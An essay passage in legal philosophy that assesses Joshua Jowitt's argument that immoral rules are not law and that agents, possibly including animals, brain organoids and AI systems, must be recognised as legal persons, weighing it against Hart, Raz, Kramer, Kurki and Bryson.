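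Jowitt has a similar complaint about Hart, who thought that a rule of recognition exists because officials accept it as a common standard. According to Jowitt, Hart gives officials no reason to accept it, and without one, law would again be commands backed by threats, the account Hart was trying to replace. Hart, however, allowed that officials might accept the rule because of tradition, self-interest or a wish to do as others do. He was describing their acceptance and did not think he had to justify it.

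Jowitt does better against Hart's use of moral disagreement. If the PGC is sound, moral disagreement doesn't show that there is no common standard. But Hart also had a reason for positivism that doesn't depend on moral scepticism. He thought that scholars who study law as a social phenomenon would gain nothing by leaving out immoral rules that otherwise work exactly as laws do. The left-handed statute would come from parliament, appear in the statute book and determine who won in court. A history of that country's law that left it out would be misleading.

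### Raz on authority

Raz took law's claim to guide people much more seriously than Kelsen did, which makes him a more difficult opponent for Jowitt. Raz held that law claims to replace people's own weighing of reasons. Suppose two farmers take a boundary dispute to an arbitrator. Her decision is useful only if they can find out what it is without having the argument again. For the same reason, Raz thought people must be able to identify the law from its sources, such as statutes and judgments, without moral reasoning. Jowitt's test, however, requires moral reasoning before anyone can be sure a statute is law.

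Jowitt also discusses the objection that law would add nothing to our reasons if it only repeated what morality already required. The rule about which side of the road to drive on answers this objection, since the PGC gives no reason to drive on the left until somebody has made the choice. It does not solve the problem of the farmers, who would still have to check the arbitrator's decision against the PGC. Jowitt can reply that the PGC is only an outer limit, and that people manage to live under constitutions whose rights provisions also call for moral judgment. That seems a fair reply. Raz's argument, taken strictly, would exclude such provisions from the test for valid law, which many lawyers would find surprising.

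Raz also objected that if law must be moral because making law is an action, the same should apply to everything else that people intentionally make. A plan for a burglary violates the PGC and nobody ought to follow it, but it is still a plan. Jowitt dismisses this objection too quickly as begging the question. He needs to say what makes an immoral law different from an immoral plan. The obvious candidate is that law claims authority over people, while a burglar's plan does not. Raz agreed that law claims authority but thought that the claim could be false. Jowitt would have to show that a false claim to authority prevents a rule from being law, but premise 2 only assumes this.

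### Kramer and inclusive positivism

Matthew Kramer is an inclusive positivist, so he thinks a legal system can include a moral test of law but need not. If a country's constitution invalidates statutes that violate basic moral rights, Kramer could agree with Jowitt that the left-handed statute is void there. He would call the statute law in a country whose officials recognise no such test.

Jowitt argues that this position is untenable because the moral test it treats as optional is compulsory. The PGC applies to all agents, including officials, so officials are never free to leave it out of their test for valid law. But here Jowitt is inferring what officials have done from what they ought to do. Kramer could agree that officials were wrong to leave morality out of their test and still report, correctly, that they had left it out.

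He would not accept the PGC in any case, because he rejects ethical rationalism, the view that reason can establish what is morally right. Jowitt therefore has two separate objections to answer. A successful defence of Gewirth would answer the objection to the PGC itself, but it would not show that legal validity depends on the PGC everywhere.

### What a positivist would lose by calling the statute law

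A positivist who accepts the PGC in full can hold that the left-handed statute is law, but that judges must not enforce it and citizens may disobey it. Jowitt also thinks the PGC can justify civil disobedience, so the two would give much the same advice. The positivist can also warn left-handed people, as a positivist could have warned Bebb, that they will probably lose in court.

The disagreement matters more once the government has fallen. Suppose a left-handed man then sues the guards who locked him up. If the statute was law, the guards acted lawfully at the time, and the new parliament may have to legislate retrospectively to compensate him. On Jowitt's view, the detention was always unlawful and a court can award compensation without new legislation. Hart discussed a similar problem about people who had informed on others under Nazi law. He preferred a retrospective statute to a court's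 pretence that the old law had never existed, because legislators would then at least be admitting that they were punishing people for what had been legal.

So the positivist does lose a legal argument that judges could use against the guards. It isn't clear that this is a reason to think she is wrong about what the law was, since Parliament could provide the remedy by statute, and helping a deserving claimant doesn't make a theory of law true.

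Jowitt denies that the dispute is only about how to use the word "law". Brian Flanagan and Guilherme de Almeida offer a possible compromise between positivism and natural law theory in *Lawful, But Not Really* (2024), which Jotwell's *What is Real Law?* discusses. Drawing on experimental jurisprudence, which studies how people apply legal concepts, they argue that the concept of law has a "dual character". Somebody could then call the left-handed statute law in one sense and deny that it was truly law in another. Many positivists could accept this. Jowitt would need more, because his test requires the second sense to determine whether a judge may apply the statute.

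### The strong claim, the weak claim and the book's reception

Jowitt's 2020 article makes the strong claim that a rule is invalid if it excludes noumenal agents. That claim depends on the whole argument from premise 1 onwards. The 2021 article makes the weaker claim that recognising these agents is "at least morally desirable", which depends only on the PGC and a legal system that ties rights to personhood.

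"Desirable" is a weak word for what the PGC would establish. If agents have rights that override all other considerations, legislators have a duty to recognise those rights in law. There is therefore a third claim between Jowitt's two, that legislators have a moral duty to recognise every agent but a statute that breaches this duty is still law. This claim is easier to defend than the strong one because it does not depend on premise 2. If it is correct, the left-handed statute would still be morally wrong, and judges would have a moral reason not to apply it.

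Jowitt may well have written the 2021 article before the article with the stronger claim, so its weaker wording probably does not mean that he had changed his mind. Its notes cite web pages he last consulted in 2018 and 2019, and his Newcastle University staff profile, *Dr Joshua Jowitt*, dates the article to 2019. The second part of his 2023 book, *Agency, Morality and Law*, returns to the strong view of legal validity, with one chapter on Raz and another on inclusive positivists, including Kramer.

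Newcastle University selected quotations from two reviews as evidence of the book's impact. The reviewer in the *American Journal of Jurisprudence* called it "methodologically rich" for connecting metaethics, moral philosophy and legal theory, and the reviewer in *Jurisprudence* called it a "well argued, compelling" effort to draw attention to a neglected tradition. The quotations praise Jowitt's method and the quality of his argument, but they don't endorse his conclusion that immoral rules are not law or include any point the reviewers dispute. The Society of Legal Scholars shortlisted the book for the 2023 Peter Birks Prize, and the Edinburgh Legal Theory Festival held a symposium on it in 2024.

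## Third step: deciding whether a particular being must be recognised

A legislator who accepts the earlier steps must still decide how to treat a particular being, such as an elephant or a computer program. She has to work out whether her legal system lets only legal persons hold rights, then whether the being is an agent, and finally whether it is a "core" or a "penumbral" legal person, the two classes in Jowitt's 2026 article. Officials must recognise core legal persons but can choose whether to recognise penumbral ones.

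### Does the law tie rights to personhood?

New York's courts hold that it does. Kurki thinks lawyers who say this have misunderstood rights.

Kurki explains two theories of rights with an example in which Maria owes Ali money. On the will theory, Ali has a right to the money because he can demand it or release Maria from the debt. On the interest theory, he has the right because Maria's duty serves his interests. A calf can't release anyone from a duty, but it has an interest in not suffering, so on the interest theory a statute against cruelty may give it a right even while it is a farmer's property. The will theory is too narrow, because infants can't control other people's duties and so would have no rights. *Why Things Can Hold Rights* points out that if only right-holders are legal persons, infants would not be legal persons either.

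Kurki's alternative is the Bundle Theory, which compares legal personhood to ownership. Both consist of separate "incidents", and a being can have more or fewer of them. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman 2026) gives fundamental legal rights and the ability to be held liable as examples. An infant is a "passive" legal person, because other people administer its rights and nobody holds it responsible. Adults of sound mind are also "active" legal persons, who manage their own affairs and are responsible for what they do.

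If Kurki is right, the "where" clause in Jowitt's thesis might never apply. But legislators would still have to give legal effect to agents' rights, and it is hard to see how they could do this while leaving an agent as property or without anyone able to sue on its behalf. Jowitt's duty would therefore become a duty to grant particular incidents of personhood. This might be more demanding than the original duty, because a parliament could not satisfy it just by declaring the agent a legal person.

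In his 2023 article on organoids, Jowitt acknowledges Kurki's criticism but goes by what the New York courts do. That is reasonable, since judges who think only persons have rights will dismiss an elephant's claim whatever the best theory of rights implies. But in his 2025 handbook chapter, Jowitt objects that newer theories of legal status leave officials as much discretion as the orthodox one does.

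### Is the being an agent?

Officials cannot make something an agent by voting, just as a parliament cannot strengthen a bridge by declaring that it will bear forty tonnes. Jowitt's 2026 article uses case studies to explore whether treating agency as a fact independent of anyone's opinion is workable in practice.

The relevant evidence is whatever shows that a being makes choices. A moth that circles a lamp may only be reacting to light. A chimpanzee that finds its stick too short, leaves, and comes back with a longer one seems to be choosing a means to an end. Evidence of other mental abilities is less direct. In 2005, Happy became the first Asian elephant to recognise herself in a mirror, and her lawyers later cited her self-awareness in court. But recognising oneself and choosing one's ends are different abilities, and an animal might have either without the other. In the case of a chimpanzee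 named Tommy, Judge Eugene Fahey came closer to Jowitt's test when he wrote of an animal that "thinks and plans".

With machines, the meaning of "agent" is also in dispute. Jowitt's 2021 article assumes what philosophers call the standard view, roughly that to act is to do something because of one's intentions. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, whom Jowitt cites, proposed a looser test, which software can pass if it interacts with its surroundings, changes its own state and adapts. A spam filter that learns from its user might pass this test without having any intentions. A legislator would have to choose a test before evidence about the filter could help settle whether it is an agent.

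### Doubt about other minds

Nobody can directly experience another being's choices, so a being could behave exactly like an agent without being one. Beyleveld and Pattinson respond to this uncertainty by comparing the two mistakes Agnes could make about Brian. She gives up some freedom unnecessarily if she treats him as an agent and he is not one, but she violates the PGC if she treats him as a thing and he is an agent. She should therefore treat him as an agent if he behaves like one. Beyleveld and Pattinson would protect a creature that shows only some signs of agency in proportion to the likelihood that it is an agent. If duties to two beings conflict, the one more likely to be an agent takes priority.

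Jowitt accepts reasoning of this kind. His 2023 article sets out four possibilities, since a being may or may not be sentient and people may or may not respect its supposed moral status. The only wrong among these is failing to respect a being that is sentient. If there is enough evidence that a being might be sentient, people should therefore treat it as sentient so far as this is "possible and meaningful", a qualification Jowitt takes from Beyleveld.

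This argument is about sentience, not agency. But the 2021 article cites the same pages of Beyleveld right after its account of Gewirth, next to works by Thomas Nagel and Jeff Sebo on other minds, so Jowitt very probably accepts precaution about agency too. It is less clear whether he accepts Beyleveld and Pattinson's weighting by probability.

He needs something like it, because his four possibilities make caution appear harmless. If a ban on organoid experiments delayed a treatment for epilepsy, it would harm patients who are certainly agents. Another difficulty is that a being can be more or less likely to be an agent, but it either is or is not a core legal person. Kurki's theory could help, because a legislature could protect a probable agent from pain and destruction now, and wait for better evidence before granting it rights to own property and make contracts.

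Precaution also limits the practical effect of mind-independence, because officials' duties depend on the evidence available to them, even though their beliefs don't determine whether a being is an agent. They may have to recognise a convincing imitation of an agent, and they cannot be expected to recognise a real agent that gives no sign of choosing anything.

### Infants

A newborn baby probably does not choose goals and act to achieve them. In his main argument about children, Jowitt responds to the claim by New York's highest court in Happy's case that only a being that can bear duties can have rights. English law does not hold children under ten criminally responsible, yet they have rights.

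The example of nine-year-olds refutes the court, but it doesn't show why a newborn must have rights on Jowitt's theory. Most nine-year-olds are plainly agents, so they show only that a being can have rights without duties. Since agency is sufficient but not necessary for legal personhood, legislators may recognise newborns. But if the theory only permitted recognition, a parliament could also lawfully refuse it, which few people would accept.

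Jowitt can argue from precaution that because newborns show some signs of agency, legislators would have to give them at least some protection. The same reasoning would cover adults with severe cognitive disabilities. But this makes a baby's rights depend on doubt about whether it is an agent, and by the same standard some adult animals would have a stronger claim than the baby.

### Companies and rivers

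Jowitt's 2026 article defines core legal persons as the beings that a constitutivist considers moral patients, and everything else as penumbral. Because the definition does not mention agents, it could include beings protected only by precaution.

Discretion over the penumbra presumably has limits, because Jowitt's test of valid law applies to rules that grant personhood as well as to rules that refuse it. If a statute made a mining company a legal person and let it drive villagers from their homes, the company's personhood would not make the statute valid.

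Companies appear to belong in the penumbra. Jowitt and Birss come close to saying this in The Middle Templar, where they treat corporate personhood as a label for specific rights and duties that society finds useful. One might object that a company can have purposes of its own. For example, a board that votes separately on each part of a plan may adopt a plan that no director supports as a whole. If this counted as the company choosing, companies might have to move into the core, because bare agency requires so little. To keep them in the penumbra, Jowitt would have to explain why only the directors are making choices.

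The Whanganui River is a simpler case. New Zealand's 2017 Act appoints people to act in the river's name because the river cannot act for itself. Under Jowitt's theory, Parliament could take away the river's personhood without wronging the river. Doing so might still wrong the Māori whose claims the Act settled, since they are agents.

### A chimpanzee, a macaque and an elephant

In 2016, a judge in Mendoza, Argentina, granted habeas corpus to Cecilia, a chimpanzee living alone in a zoo there. The judge declared her a non-human legal person and ordered her transfer to a sanctuary in Brazil. In his 2021 article, Jowitt surveys this and other cases and concludes that the law can conceivably recognise such beings. The 2026 scheme would require the judge to recognise Cecilia if she chose her ends, as chimpanzees' use of tools suggests she did.

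Jowitt also discusses *Naruto v Slater*, which began when a macaque in Indonesia took photographs of himself with David Slater's camera. Campaigners sued Slater for infringing the macaque's copyright. A federal appeals court in California rejected the claim in 2018 because the Copyright Act does not authorise animals to sue. This result can be consistent with Jowitt's theory even if Naruto is an agent, because the PGC protects what agents need in order to act, and a macaque does not need royalties to live and make choices. Naruto would have a much stronger claim against being confined.

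Happy lost in New York's highest court by five votes to two in June 2022. Jowitt thinks most of the reasons in the majority opinion fail. Chief Judge DiFiore wrote that habeas corpus is for human beings, but the constitutional provision she cited refers to "persons", and the court had to decide whether Happy was one. She also warned that rights for animals would destabilise society. Jowitt answers that this argument puts a majority's comfort ahead of a marginalised group's rights. He concludes that the decision really rested on her view that the legislature should decide the question.

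Jowitt calls the law "clearly deficient" for accepting that Happy has moral status while refusing to protect her. In a footnote, he says his earlier position was that such a situation is at best undesirable and at worst makes the validity of the legal rules uncertain. This description is more cautious than his 2020 article on AI, which implies that if Happy is an agent, the judges could not simply wait for legislators. The two dissenting judges also thought the court should decide, but their reason was that developing the common law is a judge's job.

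### Brain tissue grown in a laboratory

Human neural organoids are clusters of brain cells that scientists grow from stem cells to model regions of the brain. *Human Brain Organoid Research and Applications* reports that the law currently treats them as property.

In *The legal personhood of human brain organoids*, Kataoka, Lee and Sawai (2023) ask whether that could change, leaving moral claims aside. They consider an argument that if the end of brain activity marks a person's legal death, an organoid with such activity must be a living person. They reply that the brain death test concerns activity that integrates a whole body, and that the activity of present organoids cannot do this. The law also usually requires a natural person to have been born, and organoids have not been. But Kataoka and colleagues think a legislature could make an organoid a juridical person, as it does with companies,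 if it had a legal purpose for doing so.

Jowitt starts instead from what an organoid might experience. Organoids in a dish lack blood vessels, so their centres die as they grow. Those grafted into animals survive longer, and some have affected their hosts' behaviour. Others have produced electrical patterns similar to those of premature babies, or learned to "play" a simple computer game. Jowitt considers this evidence inconclusive but enough to justify precaution, and concludes that regulators should see such organoids as moral patients.

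Under the 2026 scheme, moral patients are core legal persons. But Gewirth argues that beings have rights because they choose, and an organoid could feel pain without being able to choose anything. Jowitt's 2023 article uses sentience because regulators already treat it as a sign of moral worth, so they can accept its advice without accepting Gewirth. This makes the advice more persuasive, but to place organoids in the core, Jowitt would need evidence that they choose ends. Learning a game is weak evidence, since it might involve only trained responses. On the agency test, organoids are probably penumbral for now, though precaution could require some protection as they develop.

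Jowitt wants organoids to have at least the protection that British law gives to laboratory animals. In a 2024 briefing, Jowitt adds that regulators should act before any organoid becomes sentient, because judges say they lack the expertise and authority to settle legal status later.

Jowitt then served on the working group for the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids*, published in May 2026. The recommendations in Progress Educational Trust's *Securing an ethical future for research using neural organoids* include best-practice guidance covering the welfare of animals receiving transplants, new Home Office guidance on such transplants, and a review of how donors give consent. A regulator could adopt all of these without deciding whether an organoid can be a legal person.

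### Machines

Stephen Thaler applied for patents naming his AI system DABUS as the inventor. In 2021 the Court of Appeal, with Birss as one of the judges, held that only a human being can be an inventor under the Patents Act 1977, so DABUS had no right to a patent that could pass to Thaler. The Supreme Court agreed.

Jowitt and Birss wrote in 2024 that neither DABUS nor the law was "there yet" on whether a machine could be an inventor. They were not addressing whether DABUS was an agent with rights to freedom and well-being. They were open to a future machine holding only one transferable right, which would give it a very limited legal personhood. Their remark about DABUS does not settle the status of later systems.

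Some American legislators want to settle the matter in advance. Idaho passed the first law against non-human personhood in 2022, after its sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned of orangutans with rights and brothels staffed by robots. The law covers AI, animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects. Utah's 2024 statute forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for a similar list. Its sponsor said it identified personhood "as a human being, and that's it", but Liebman observes that corporations keep their status.

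Utah's distinction between granting and recognising matters a great deal in Jowitt's scheme, because a legislature may refuse to grant personhood to a river but may not forbid courts to recognise a core person. The same statute could be valid for lakes, invalid for chimpanzees that are agents, and valid for AI systems until one of them became an agent or gave officials good enough evidence that it was. Jowitt and Birss mention the Utah law without condemning it, as an example of a legislature dealing with the question. But in his 2020 article, Jowitt asks whether British and European proposals are "future-proofed" for AI that reaches the threshold, and a ban with no exception for agents would seem not to be.

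AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* notes that the bans on AI personhood do not address whether a non-person may run a corporation. An AI system might therefore control a company's legal rights without having any of its own. That could be useful to the system, but it would not satisfy Jowitt, because the company's owners could replace the system whenever they liked.

### Bryson's case against AI personhood

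Bryson, Diamantis and Grant (2017) wrote *Of, For, and By the People* while the European Union was considering legal personhood for AI. They call such personhood "morally unnecessary and legally troublesome". They argue that the difficulty of holding "electronic persons" accountable for violating other people's rights outweighs the highly precarious moral interests that personhood might protect.

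A Canadian case shows why accountability worries them. Air Canada tried to avoid liability for its chatbot's bad advice by suggesting the chatbot had acted of its own accord. The argument failed, but if the chatbot had been a legal person with no money, the customer might have been unable to recover any compensation.

Bryson goes further in her 2026 blog post *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, arguing that nobody can build an artefact that is a peer to a human. She says that giving responsibility to anything people can manufacture and quickly copy would make it a means for capital to exercise power. She accepts that the largest AI models are harder to copy, but regards them as corporate infrastructure.

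In a 2020 article, Jowitt replies that the 2017 definition of legal personhood is too narrow, because agency alone is enough for that status, whatever a being's origins. He can accept the accountability problem, since a legislature could give a machine rights without making it liable, as with children, and leave its manufacturer to pay for any damage.

If being a "peer" means being an agent, Bryson and Jowitt disagree about a matter of fact. She thinks no artefact could be an agent, while he leaves the possibility open. If she is right, AI systems will always be penumbral, and Jowitt could accept her objections as good reasons for legislators not to recognise them. But a machine that is easy to copy may still be able to choose. If somebody copied Agnes, there would be two agents. Copying is a stronger objection to recognising machines than to calling them agents, because of the consequences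 recognition would have. This is a problem for Jowitt too, since under the PGC a million copies would have the same rights as a million people.

Even if everyone agreed that a particular machine was an agent, Bryson and colleagues could still weigh its interests against the disadvantages of making it a legal person, and advise a legislature to refuse. Jowitt would allow only other agents' rights to count against the machine's. This moral disagreement is smaller than it seems, because the disadvantages that most concern Bryson and colleagues are violations of people's rights. If the legislature refused when other agents' rights did not justify it, Bryson and colleagues' argument would still allow the refusal to be law, whereas Jowitt would deny that it was. No discovery about machines could settle this second disagreement, because it depends on whether a rule must give agents an adequate reason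 to comply before it counts as law.
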